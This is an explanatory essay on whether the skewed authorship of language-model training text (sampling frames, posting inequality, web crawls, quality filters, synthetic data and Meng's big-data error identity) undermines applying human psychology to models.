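# Unrepresentative web training data and whether human psychology applies to language models

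## What does it mean that training text is not a stratified sample?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large body of text that its developers collect mostly from the internet. People wrote most of that text, and the resulting models answer questionnaires, give opinions and play characters in ways that look human. Researchers have begun to describe them in psychological terms, such as personality, attitude and bias. Some have gone further and proposed that models could substitute for human research participants. The psychologist Lin (2024) examines and rejects this proposal in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*.

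A common objection to applying human psychology to language models is that the people who wrote the training text are not a stratified sample of humanity. "Stratified sample" comes from survey statistics, where it has an exact meaning.

### Populations, frames and samples

Suppose a government wants to know what share of the country's adults trust their neighbours. All of the country's adults are the target population. To choose whom to survey, the surveyors need a sampling frame, which is a list of the population or something that serves as one, such as a population register or a telephone directory. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand* names the electoral roll as the survey's frame. The roll gives each voter's age, address and occupation.

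With a frame, the surveyors can draw a probability sample. Hubbard, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Design*, define this as a sample in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances do not have to be equal. In a simple random sample they are equal, but by bad luck such a sample may include very few people from a small region. A stratified sample removes that risk. The surveyors first divide the frame into groups, called strata, and then draw at random within each one, so that every group has a share they fixed in advance. For an imaginary country with two regions, a sample of 1,000 adults in proportion to the census might look like this:

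| | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–50 | Over 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 180 | 180 | 240 | 600 |
| South | 100 | 120 | 180 | 400 |
| Total | 280 | 300 | 420 | 1,000 |

The surveyors could also deliberately oversample a group relative to its share of the census, for example by interviewing 300 young southerners to study them closely. They would know how much they had oversampled that group and could give each of its members less weight in the national figure.

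Random selection also lets them calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true value. If half of 1,000 people in a simple random sample trust their neighbours, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or about 0.016. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly three percentage points on either side. Stratifying by age and region narrows the interval if trust varies with age or region, and has little effect otherwise.

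Suppose someone instead takes 1,000 comments about neighbours from an internet forum. The commenters selected themselves by joining the forum and choosing to write, and the 1,000 comments may come from far fewer than 1,000 people. In *A lurking bias*, Vuorio and Horne (2023) counted 49 million comments by 2.5 million Reddit users in January 2015. The most active 1% of users wrote 25% of the comments, and the most active 10% wrote 68%. A random draw of 1,000 comments from that month would therefore contain about 680 from the most active tenth of commenters and none from people who only read.

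The margin-of-error formula would still give three points for such a draw, but that margin would apply to the share of all comments in the archive that express trust, not to the share of adults who feel it. The comments are a non-probability sample of the country's adults, which means that the chance of any given adult being included is unknown, and for many adults it is zero.

Non-probability samples are sometimes accurate. The American magazine *Literary Digest* ran mail-in polls on presidential elections from 1920 and picked the winner every time until 1936, when it was wrong despite receiving 2.3 million ballots. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) describe this record in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, a review for the main American association of pollsters. They do not rule out such samples, but conclude that an inference from one is only as good as its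 assumptions about who ended up in the data. A self-selected sample may be badly wrong or nearly right, and it is impossible to tell which from the sample alone.

### How a model learns from its corpus

Training has two stages. In pretraining, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token the human author wrote. A very large number of these adjustments produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in the manner of similar texts in the corpus.

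Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the version that Lin describes, developers first train the model on a curated set of instructions paired with good responses. Human evaluators then rank alternative responses, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the kinds of answer they ranked highly. Developers may also use feedback from other AI systems. The preferences of the people who write the examples and rank the answers also affect the model, and these people aren't a random sample of humanity either.

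Lin illustrates the effect of each stage with the unfinished sentence "Mao Zedong was...". He expects that a model without this human feedback would complete it more negatively if trained only on English or traditional Chinese text, and more positively if trained only on simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. A model tuned for neutrality would probably reply that Mao was a Chinese communist revolutionary. This is a thought experiment, not a measurement, but it shows why an assistant's answers cannot simply be read as the average opinion of the people who wrote its training text.

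### Two claims in one objection

The objection also depends on the idea of a psychological construct, a property such as extraversion, anxiety or prejudice that psychologists cannot observe directly and instead infer from behaviour. To measure extraversion, a psychologist can ask people whether they enjoy parties, start conversations and dislike being alone. If the same people tend to say yes to all three, and their scores also predict how they act, the psychologist has some evidence that the questionnaire measures a real tendency. Validating a construct means accumulating such evidence, and until recently all of it came from living beings, mostly humans.

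The argument "the training corpus is not a stratified sample, so human psychology does not apply to language models" combines two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the people who wrote the corpus selected themselves, so a model that learns from them need not resemble people in general. Atari, Xue and colleagues argue in *Which Humans?* that people outside WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet and to produce text that AI companies can easily collect. We need evidence about who writes online to know how large the resulting skew is. A self-selected group, like the *Literary Digest*'s readers, can still match the population on some questions.

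The other claim is that a test psychologists have validated on people may measure a different construct, or none, when a model takes it, whatever text the model learned from. Lin argues that tests made for humans rely on background psychological mechanisms that a model may lack. For example, a person asked about their confidence reports how sure they feel, but researchers often measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. The two quantities may not mean the same thing even when both are "90%".

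Neither claim implies the other. If a perfect stratified sample of the world's adults had written the corpus, the complaint about authors would disappear, but it would still be an open question whether a model's score on an anxiety questionnaire measured anxiety. Lin likewise writes that even a perfectly representative model might not capture the psychology of the people behind its data. Conversely, psychology students at an American university are a poor sample of humanity, yet each has a personality that a good questionnaire can measure. The skew of the corpus is therefore a reason to doubt that a model resembles people in general, but not by itself a reason to doubt that psychological concepts apply to it.

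### Psychology's own samples

Much psychological research resembles the example of the students. If findings had to come from stratified samples, most of psychology would fail the requirement along with the models. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), which introduced the term WEIRD, cites the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's count of samples in leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of those samples, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

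This matters because people in different populations respond differently. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative experiments on perception, fairness, reasoning and other subjects, and found large differences between populations, with WEIRD participants often at one end of the range. Among the 16 societies in one set of comparisons, Americans were the most susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length appear unequal. Henrich and colleagues still expect people everywhere to share a great deal, but they argue that narrow samples cannot show which findings apply to everyone.

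They say it is safe to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that the trait varies little between populations, or if the sample comes from near the middle of the human range. Both conditions apply directly to training text. A skewed corpus may not affect how well a model represents a nearly universal trait, but it may badly distort how the model represents moral or political attitudes.

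Later counts show that the kinds of people who take part have changed, but where they live has changed only modestly. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated the analysis on the same six journals for 2014 to 2018. The American share of samples had fallen to 62%, mostly because more samples came from Europe. In the social psychology journal, students made up 42% of samples, and 35% came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. Those workers are younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than the American public. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, found a similar pattern in five British journals. Of the 1,293 samples published there between 2021 and 2023, 67.6% were Western and 1.2% were African. Researchers had recruited 36.6% of all the samples, and 59%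 of those in social psychology, through online platforms like Mechanical Turk.

Much recent psychology therefore relies on people who chose to sign up on a website. Training corpora have a similar selection problem, since they draw on people who chose to write online.

Some research does sample whole populations. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has questioned more than 450,000 people in 120 countries about religion, trust, politics and family, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Its South Korean survey resembles the imaginary one above. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* describes a target of 1,200 adults, allocated across eight regions according to the census. The sex and age shares of the final sample were within a percentage point of the census figures.

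Even so, the survey doesn't fully meet the textbook standard for sampling. The Korean fieldwork left out the island of Jeju, and interviewers could talk to people in cafés when a home visit was difficult. IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013) reproduces the rules for earlier waves, which favour full probability samples but let interviewers fill quotas inside small areas that the organisers have picked at random. The European Social Survey is stricter and requires random selection of individuals at every stage.

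### Known respondents and unknown authors

A random draw also doesn't guarantee a random set of respondents, because many people refuse to answer. In Bailey and Brick (2024), *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, Michael Bailey examines a Pew Research Center poll that contacted people at random. Among those who answered, the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low and the share with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high.

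Bailey could state those errors because Pew knew who its respondents were, and the same knowledge lets researchers partly correct them. Suppose people under 35 make up 30% of a population but only 200 of 1,000 respondents, and 60% of them agree with a statement, compared with 40% of everyone older. The raw result is 44% agreement. Counting each young respondent as 1.5 people and each older one as 0.875 restores the age groups' true shares and raises the estimate to 46%.

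Weighting of this sort works only if the young people who answered resemble the young people who did not. Baker and colleagues quote the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described this problem in 1934. Two Italian researchers had chosen a sample that matched their country's averages on seven characteristics, but it often matched poorly on others. Weighting also cannot add people who had no chance of being in the sample. Bailey and Brick make this point about opt-in panels, the pools of volunteers who answer online surveys for rewards. People without internet access cannot join, and researchers cannot assume that any respondent's answers represent theirs.

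A training corpus lacks most of the information that even this imperfect repair requires. Most documents come with no record of the author's age, schooling or country, or of which other documents the same person wrote. Developers can change how much of the corpus comes from each language or website, but they cannot give more weight to, say, older people with little schooling, because they do not know which pages those people wrote. Pretraining then compresses all the documents into one set of parameters, in which individual authors can no longer be separated and reweighted. A psychologist's participants may be just as unrepresentative, but researchers can record each participant's characteristics, which lets others describe the skew and correct some of it.

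Psychologists often fail to record these characteristics. Petrutiu and colleagues found that 94.8% of studies reported gender, but only 53% reported education, 36.7% race and 26.5% socio-economic status. Even the country was missing for 13.1% of samples. Online recruits may also misdescribe themselves. In one opt-in panel that Bailey and Brick mention, more than 5% of respondents said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The advantage of human samples is therefore smallest for cheap online studies and largest for surveys like the Korean one, where the fieldwork company phoned 30% of respondents afterwards to verify their answers.

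## Who writes the text that models learn from?

Researchers can't phone the people who wrote a training corpus to check who they are, as a survey company can with its respondents, but they can study how a person's writing gets into the corpus. The person has to be able to write, get online and publish something. A crawler, which is a program that copies web pages by following links, has to reach the page. Developers then choose which languages to keep and run software that discards pages with low quality scores. Some people drop out at each step, and those who remain contribute very different amounts of text.

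### Getting online and publishing

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 (ITU, 2026). The remaining 2 billion can appear in web text only when others write about them or put their words online. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The worldwide gaps by sex, location and age are smaller. Online access reaches 79% of men and 74% of women, and 82% of people in cities and 63% in the countryside. Among people aged 15 to 24, 86% are online, compared with 74% of everyone else.

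Most internet users can send messages, but fewer can create content. ITU (2025) found that rural users nearly match urban users in communication skills but lag well behind them in creating digital content. Education was the strongest predictor of digital skills overall. In the 19 countries with data, the most and least educated users differed substantially in content creation.

The sociologist Jen Schradie calls this second divide digital production inequality. She summarises her American research in *The AI Gap and Digital Production Inequality*. Her first study compared social classes on ten activities, from blogging to posting photos, and found a class gap across them even among people who were already online. She attributes the gap mainly to who owns and controls the means of producing content, such as a computer of one's own, so she doubts that it will close by itself as internet access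 spreads. The study is from about 2011, so it predates much of the text in current corpora.

Schradie's results for race differ from those for class. Black Americans were less likely than white Americans to be online, but among people who were online, Black Americans were more likely to blog. A group's share of internet users is therefore an unreliable guide to its share of online authors.

### A small share of users writes most of the posts

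Even among people who publish, a few write far more than the rest. Kim and Noh (2025) measured this in *Disproportionate Voices*, using 260 million comments that 6.2 million users posted between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, the largest news site in South Korea. On average over those years, the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments and the least active half wrote 14.99%. Almost everyone in South Korea has internet access, so the imbalance comes mostly from people's choices about whether to write. The figures leave out readers who never commented, so the imbalance among all readers is larger.

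The Reddit counts in the previous section were even more lopsided, with the most active tenth writing 68% of the comments. The Pew Research Center reported in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adult Twitter users had written 97% of the tweets by American adults.

If heavy and light commenters wrote in the same way, this concentration would matter less. Kim and Noh used a language classifier to label a sample of comments from users at different levels of activity, and found that they wrote differently:

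| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Most active 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Most active 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

"Uncivil" here means rude or insulting, while "hateful" means derogatory towards a social group. By the usual statistical conventions, the differences between the groups are small to moderate. Four other Korean language models produced the same pattern. The most active users dominated most in political news, and their share rose before presidential elections. A model trained on such comments would learn from text that is more hostile than what the average commenter writes, and would learn about politics from an especially narrow group.

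Organisations write much of the text on the web. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page describing their creators, and classified 7.7 million of them, about three quarters, as belonging to organisations. Many of these are businesses, which describe their products and services in the voice of the company. Of the 2.6 million sites belonging to individuals, 1.1 million were by people who gave themselves a role in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. Writers and photographers, unlike most workers, have professional reasons to keep a website.

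Governments publish too, but their news outlets supply only a small share of pages. FineWeb is an open corpus of English web pages that many researchers use for pretraining. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) attributes between 0.2% and 0.5% of FineWeb's pages from crawls between 2013 and 2020 to state media.

### Crawlers and languages

FineWeb and many other corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies part of the web every month or so and gives the copies away. The February 2026 crawl collected 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains (Vaughan, 2026, *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*). The accompanying map of links listed 134.2 million domains, more than three times as many.

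Public crawls never include private messages, emails or posts behind a login, although these make up much of what ordinary people write. Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl complies with these files and limits the load it puts on any one server. It warns that, as a result, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive.

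The mixture of languages departs a long way from the mixture of speakers. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of speakers worldwide. The last column below divides one by the other:

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
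|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has roughly 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports similar shares for the July 2026 crawl, with 40.6% for English, 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. Persian has more pages than Arabic despite having far fewer speakers, so the number of speakers explains only part of a language's presence on the web.

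These are shares of one archive, and estimates for the whole web vary widely. W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that about 20% of all web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. If OBDILCI is even roughly right, Chinese speakers publish a great deal that Common Crawl does not collect, and this gap accounts for much of their underrepresentation in the archive. The methods differ too much to settle the question.

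Common Crawl's staff are trying to widen its coverage. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) writes that the archive should be "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. In one project, volunteers suggest addresses of pages in languages other than English, each of which can lead the crawler to many more pages. Vaughan counted more than 4,700 additions from 67 people in an earlier progress report. But even a perfectly representative archive would represent only the people and organisations that publish on the open web.

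A handful of publishers can supply nearly all the text in a small language. *Infini-News* (2026) describes ten years of Common Crawl's separate news archive, in which English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each gain millions of articles a month. The low-resource languages the paper plots gain four to six orders of magnitude fewer. In some months the crawler found only one eligible publisher in such a language, or none.

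In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) found similar concentration in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, which together hold 30.9 billion documents. They used web addresses to assign documents to regions, then grouped them by language and region. The group for English in the United Kingdom had 1.33 billion documents, while the group for Chichewa in Malawi had 546 documents. Of the groups with enough text to analyse, 34% drew more than half of their documents from a single domain.

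Al Ghussin and colleagues stress that a web address is weak evidence of where an author lives, and they could assign a region to only 25.6% of documents. Exact ratios between countries would therefore mean little. The finding that text is concentrated on single domains is more reliable, because it requires only counting the sites that supply each group.

### How quality filters work

Most of what a crawler collects is unsuitable for training, including menus, privacy notices, spam and repetitive computer-generated pages. Developers remove this material with automatic filters, and some of these filters also remove ordinary writing by people.

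*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) studies the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by rebuilding it from the published description. The filter is a classifier that learns to distinguish a set of reference texts from random pages of Common Crawl. Developers are less likely to keep pages with low scores. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the estimated probability that a page belongs with the reference texts, so "quality" here means resemblance to the texts the developers chose as a reference.

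The reference texts for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In an open copy of the web page collection, 1% of the domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were British and American news outlets such as the BBC and the *Guardian*. The Reddit users whose votes selected the pages were also an unusual group. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 Pew figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were men, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative.

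To see whose writing such a filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues used newspapers written by American high-school students. A school's location can be matched with census data, which gives some information about the students' circumstances. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019. The collection is not a random sample of school newspapers, because it covers only schools that used one particular website template.

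Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas received higher scores on average. A regression on 968 of the schools estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Any one of the following went with a score one percentage point higher:

- an urban share of the county's population 14 points higher
- a share of adults with a degree 17 points higher
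- home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

Each of these effects is modest, but they add up. By the same estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than a school of the same size and type in a wholly rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

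The subject of an article mattered far more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

The filter's scores did not match other ideas of quality very well. Articles from factually unreliable news sources scored as highly as articles from reliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than the self-published fiction in another collection. In essays for an English-language exam, the assigned topic predicted the filter's score much better than the human grade did.

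### Testing ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy and colleagues examined a much wider range of filters and authors. For each of the 10.3 million websites, they took the page about its creators and one other page chosen at random. Software extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from the first page, and ten filters scored the other. Four of the filters were language detectors, which developers use to pick out English text. Five scored pages higher if they resembled reference texts such as Wikipedia. The last was a set of rules that DeepMind wrote in 2021 for its Gopher model. The rules discard pages that are too short or repetitive, contain too many symbols, or lack common words such as "the" and "of".

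The Gopher rules have fixed thresholds, so their removal rates show what the filter would do in practice:

| Grouping | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Type of creator | Individuals, 25.9% | Organisations, 28.3% |
| Role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Topic of the site | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |

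The gap between regions is small. A page from Northern Europe was about 1.07 times as likely to survive as one from Eastern Asia. By comparison, a resident of a high-income country is 2.9 times as likely to be online as a resident of a low-income one. The gap between occupations is much larger, partly because designers' pages often consist of pictures with little text and many fashion pages list products.

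For the filters without fixed rules, Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A filter built like GPT-3's removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. When they simulated a very strict filter that keeps only the highest-scoring tenth, it kept 38% of pages by news correspondents and 34% of those by historians. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. A country's gross domestic product had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

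Language detectors were more likely to remove pages from Asian websites, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although it removed only 5.2% of pages overall. Some pages were removed because the detector misclassified foreign names and places as another language. Others mixed languages, for example by giving the same text in English and Chinese. English writing by an author in Asia is therefore slightly more likely to be excluded.

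In both studies, quality filters selected mainly by topic and style, and they disadvantaged social groups mostly because those groups write about different things. The evidence on personal writing is mixed. The GPT-3 filter gave lower scores to student articles written in the first person, but nearly all the filters in the larger study kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even on the same topic. Both studies tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in sequence, so small gaps can add up.

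### Filters in current corpora

Both studies describe filters from about 2020 to 2023, and practice has changed since then. The Gopher rules have changed less than the classifiers. FineWeb, which dates from 2024, uses many of these rules after a language detector, and it was still important enough for Al Ghussin and colleagues to audit in September 2026. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of FineWeb, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. That classifier was trained on ratings by Llama 3, one of Meta's language models.

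Another open corpus, DCLM-Baseline, comes from DCLM-Pool, which holds more than 240 trillion tokens according to Wilson and colleagues. DCLM-Baseline's developers kept pages that resemble either instruction-and-answer examples, many of them written by AI, or popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The removal rates in the two older studies do not apply to these corpora, but the mechanism does, because each classifier still compares pages with a standard that somebody chose. A preference for educational pages probably favours teachers and technical writers over people who write about their own lives, but measuring this would require an experiment like Lucy and colleagues' on the newer filters. Companies that sell the most capable models publish much less about their filters than the makers of open corpora.

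### What people choose to write down

Each author also selects what to write about. Someone who drives to work 200 times without incident and crashes once is likely to write about the crash. Few people write that they locked the door or that the grass was green, because their readers assume it. As a result, the frequency of an event in text differs from its frequency in life, which computational linguists call reporting bias. A stratified sample of authors would not remove this bias, because people in every stratum leave out what seems too ordinary to mention.

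Popularity adds to the effect. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that widely shared articles tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. A corpus built from links that Reddit users upvoted will contain more such material than people encounter in an average day. Similarly, the Naver stories with the most readers had the most unequal participation among commenters.

People also write for an audience. The website descriptions that Lucy and colleagues used are a clear example, because the writers chose which facts about themselves to mention. Writers who named any roles listed 5.5 on average. Someone might write "designer, entrepreneur and mother" and leave out a period of unemployment. People answering psychologists' questionnaires may also shade their answers to look good, but they all answer the same questions, while people writing their own website descriptions also choose which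 topics to cover.

What people prefer to talk about also varies with social class. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this when they collected posts and videos for *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They could find poorer authors by searching for discussions of poverty, benefits and frugal living. Richer people seldom discuss their own wealth, so the researchers looked for hobbies such as golf and sailing instead. Money worries are therefore visible in this sort of text, while wealth is mostly hidden. The groups also differed in style. On Reddit, poorer authors used shorter words and more pronouns and adverbs.

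In fiction, first-person statements usually describe a character rather than the writer. One early training collection, the Toronto BookCorpus, consists of 7,185 self-published novels. A narrator's confession to murder is some evidence of what readers enjoy, but little evidence of what novelists do. Jokes, role-play and advertising also misrepresent their writers to some degree. The corpus therefore records characters and poses as well as the people who invented them, and pretraining gives the model no labels to distinguish them.

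### Books, code and machine-written text

Developers supplement the crawled web with other sources. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but Gururangan and colleagues report that its editors are disproportionately male and urban and that a few of them write most of the content. In Books3, a large collection of pirated e-books that developers used for several models, the authors who appear most often are American and British, and many wrote romances, mysteries or children's books. Computer code comes from programmers. Companies also pay publishers for access to newspapers and other protected text, which adds some of the professional writing that crawlers miss. But in 2018 racial minorities made up only 17% of American newsroom staff, compared with 37% of the population.

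Developers use existing models to write an increasing amount of the training text for new ones, including textbooks, exercises, explanations and conversations. Wilson and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4, which was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens, around 40% of them synthetic. The share varies by model, and Phi-4 is a deliberate experiment with synthetic data, so it should not be treated as representative of the whole industry.

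Synthetic text makes it harder to say who the author is. The model that wrote it learned from a skewed corpus and then went through post-training, and the developers who requested it chose the subjects and the style. Developers could use this control to add topics and languages that the web lacks. But if they ask a model for 1,000 essays by Malawian farmers, it will base them on what other people, and other models, have written about such farmers, and the corpus will contain no more writing by farmers than before.

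Web crawlers also collect machine-made text unintentionally, along with everything else. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 combinations of language and region in which every document came from a single domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. A developer who counted documents would conclude that the corpus covered these regions, but the people who live there may not have written any of the text.

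## Why does more text not remove the bias?

Training corpora contain trillions of words, but their size does not guarantee that the peculiarities of their authors average out. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) argues that even the largest training set is a sample, because nobody can collect everything people say and write. This was a reply to an anonymous reviewer of the paper, who had argued that training sets had become so large that they were "the entire data universe" and not samples.

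A larger dataset reduces random error, because chance differences between people cancel out as their answers accumulate. It does not reduce the error that comes from some kinds of people being more likely to end up in the data, because each new batch overrepresents the same kinds of people. Meng (2018) derived a short formula for the total error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

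### Meng's identity

Suppose each person in a population of N either agrees or disagrees with a statement. Let G be 1 for a person who agrees and 0 for a person who disagrees. Let R be 1 for a person whose answer is in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. A dataset of n answers covers a share f = n/N of the population.

Write E for an average over the whole population. The share of agreement in the dataset is the number of people in it who agree, divided by the number of people in it, or E(RG)/E(R). The true share is E(G). The error is the difference:

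error = E(RG)/E(R) − E(G) = [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)] / E(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its average is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1−f)/f), so if σ is the standard deviation of G:

**error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ**

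Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between agreeing with the statement and being in the dataset. If people who agree are more likely to be included, ρ is positive and the dataset overstates agreement.

The middle factor depends only on coverage. It is 9.95 when the dataset covers 1% of the population, 1 when it covers half, and 0 when it covers everyone. The last factor, σ, measures how much people's answers differ. If everyone agreed, σ would be 0 and a single answer would be enough. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split.

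The identity is exact for any dataset, however people got into it, as long as the recorded answers are true. But nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. Finding ρ requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result. ρ also differs from question to question, so the same dataset can be accurate about one opinion and badly wrong about another.

### Why 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

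Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To estimate ρ, he compared the unweighted answers in a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with the votes cast in each state. On average, ρ was close to zero for Clinton's supporters but about −0.005 for Trump's.

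With f = 0.01 and an almost evenly split electorate, the error in Trump's share is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of √(0.25/400), which is also 2.5 points. Meng therefore gives the 2.3 million answers an effective sample size of about 400, meaning that a simple random sample of that size would have the same expected squared error. For a large population the formula is approximately:

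effective sample size = f / ((1−f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

Someone who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points, even though the estimate was off by 2.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because a larger dataset makes its users more confident in the wrong answer.

A small difference in behaviour is enough to produce a correlation of −0.005. Suppose half of all voters support Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters answer a poll, compared with 1.05% of other voters. The correlation between supporting Trump and answering the poll is then −0.005, and Trump supporters make up 47.5% of the respondents instead of 50%.

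Now suppose that ten times as many people in each group answer, which is 9.5% of Trump supporters and 10.5% of the rest. Trump supporters still make up 47.5% of the answers, which now number 23 million. The middle factor of the identity falls from 9.95 to 3, but ρ grows in magnitude to −0.017, which cancels the gain and leaves the effective sample size at 400. Similarly, a developer who collects ten times as much text from the same mixture of authors gets the same skew. More text helps if it comes from people who were underrepresented before.

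Very high coverage can also make up for poor selection. Meng compares official records covering 80% of a population with a survey of 1% of it that has a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Web text cannot cover that much of humanity, because about a quarter of people are offline. Its coverage of opinions on any particular subject is much lower still, because it includes only the people who have written about that subject.

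Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found errors of this kind in real surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). One survey asked about 250,000 Facebook users a week whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. In April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10, and by May it overestimated the share of vaccinated American adults by 17 percentage points. An Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 respondents per wave, but Ipsos had recruited them from a random sample of postal addresses and lent tablets to those without internet access. Its estimate was 4.2 points too high in mid-May, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its accuracy came from careful recruitment rather than small size, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure.

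A few authors write much of the text, which further limits how much it can show about people in general. Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective size of a sample in which some people count more than others, and it applies here if each author is weighted by how much they wrote. On Reddit, the most active tenth of commenters wrote 68% of the comments. Even if activity were equal within that tenth and equal within the rest, 1,000 commenters would provide only as much information as about 210 people with one comment each. This loss is in addition to any bias in who comments at all.

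### A model learns more than one average

Meng's identity describes the error in a single average. A language model learns something more detailed, namely how text tends to continue in each of a vast number of contexts. A toy corpus shows why this matters. Two groups, A and B, are equally large, but A writes nine times as much:

| Group | Share of population | Share of text | Members who agree with a statement |
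|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose two groups are equal in size, but the first writes 90% of the text. In the first group, 80% of people agree with a claim, compared with 30% in the second. If every text gives its author's opinion and the people who write are typical of their group, the share of texts that express agreement is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The share of people who agree is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. Collecting more text in the same proportions would not bring the first figure closer to the second.

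Pretraining penalizes the model for each text by −log of the probability it gave to the words that came next. Suppose a share q of the texts in some context continue with "agree", and the model gives that continuation probability p. The average penalty is −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p), which is lowest when p = q. The best prediction in each context is therefore the frequency in that context, not in the corpus as a whole.

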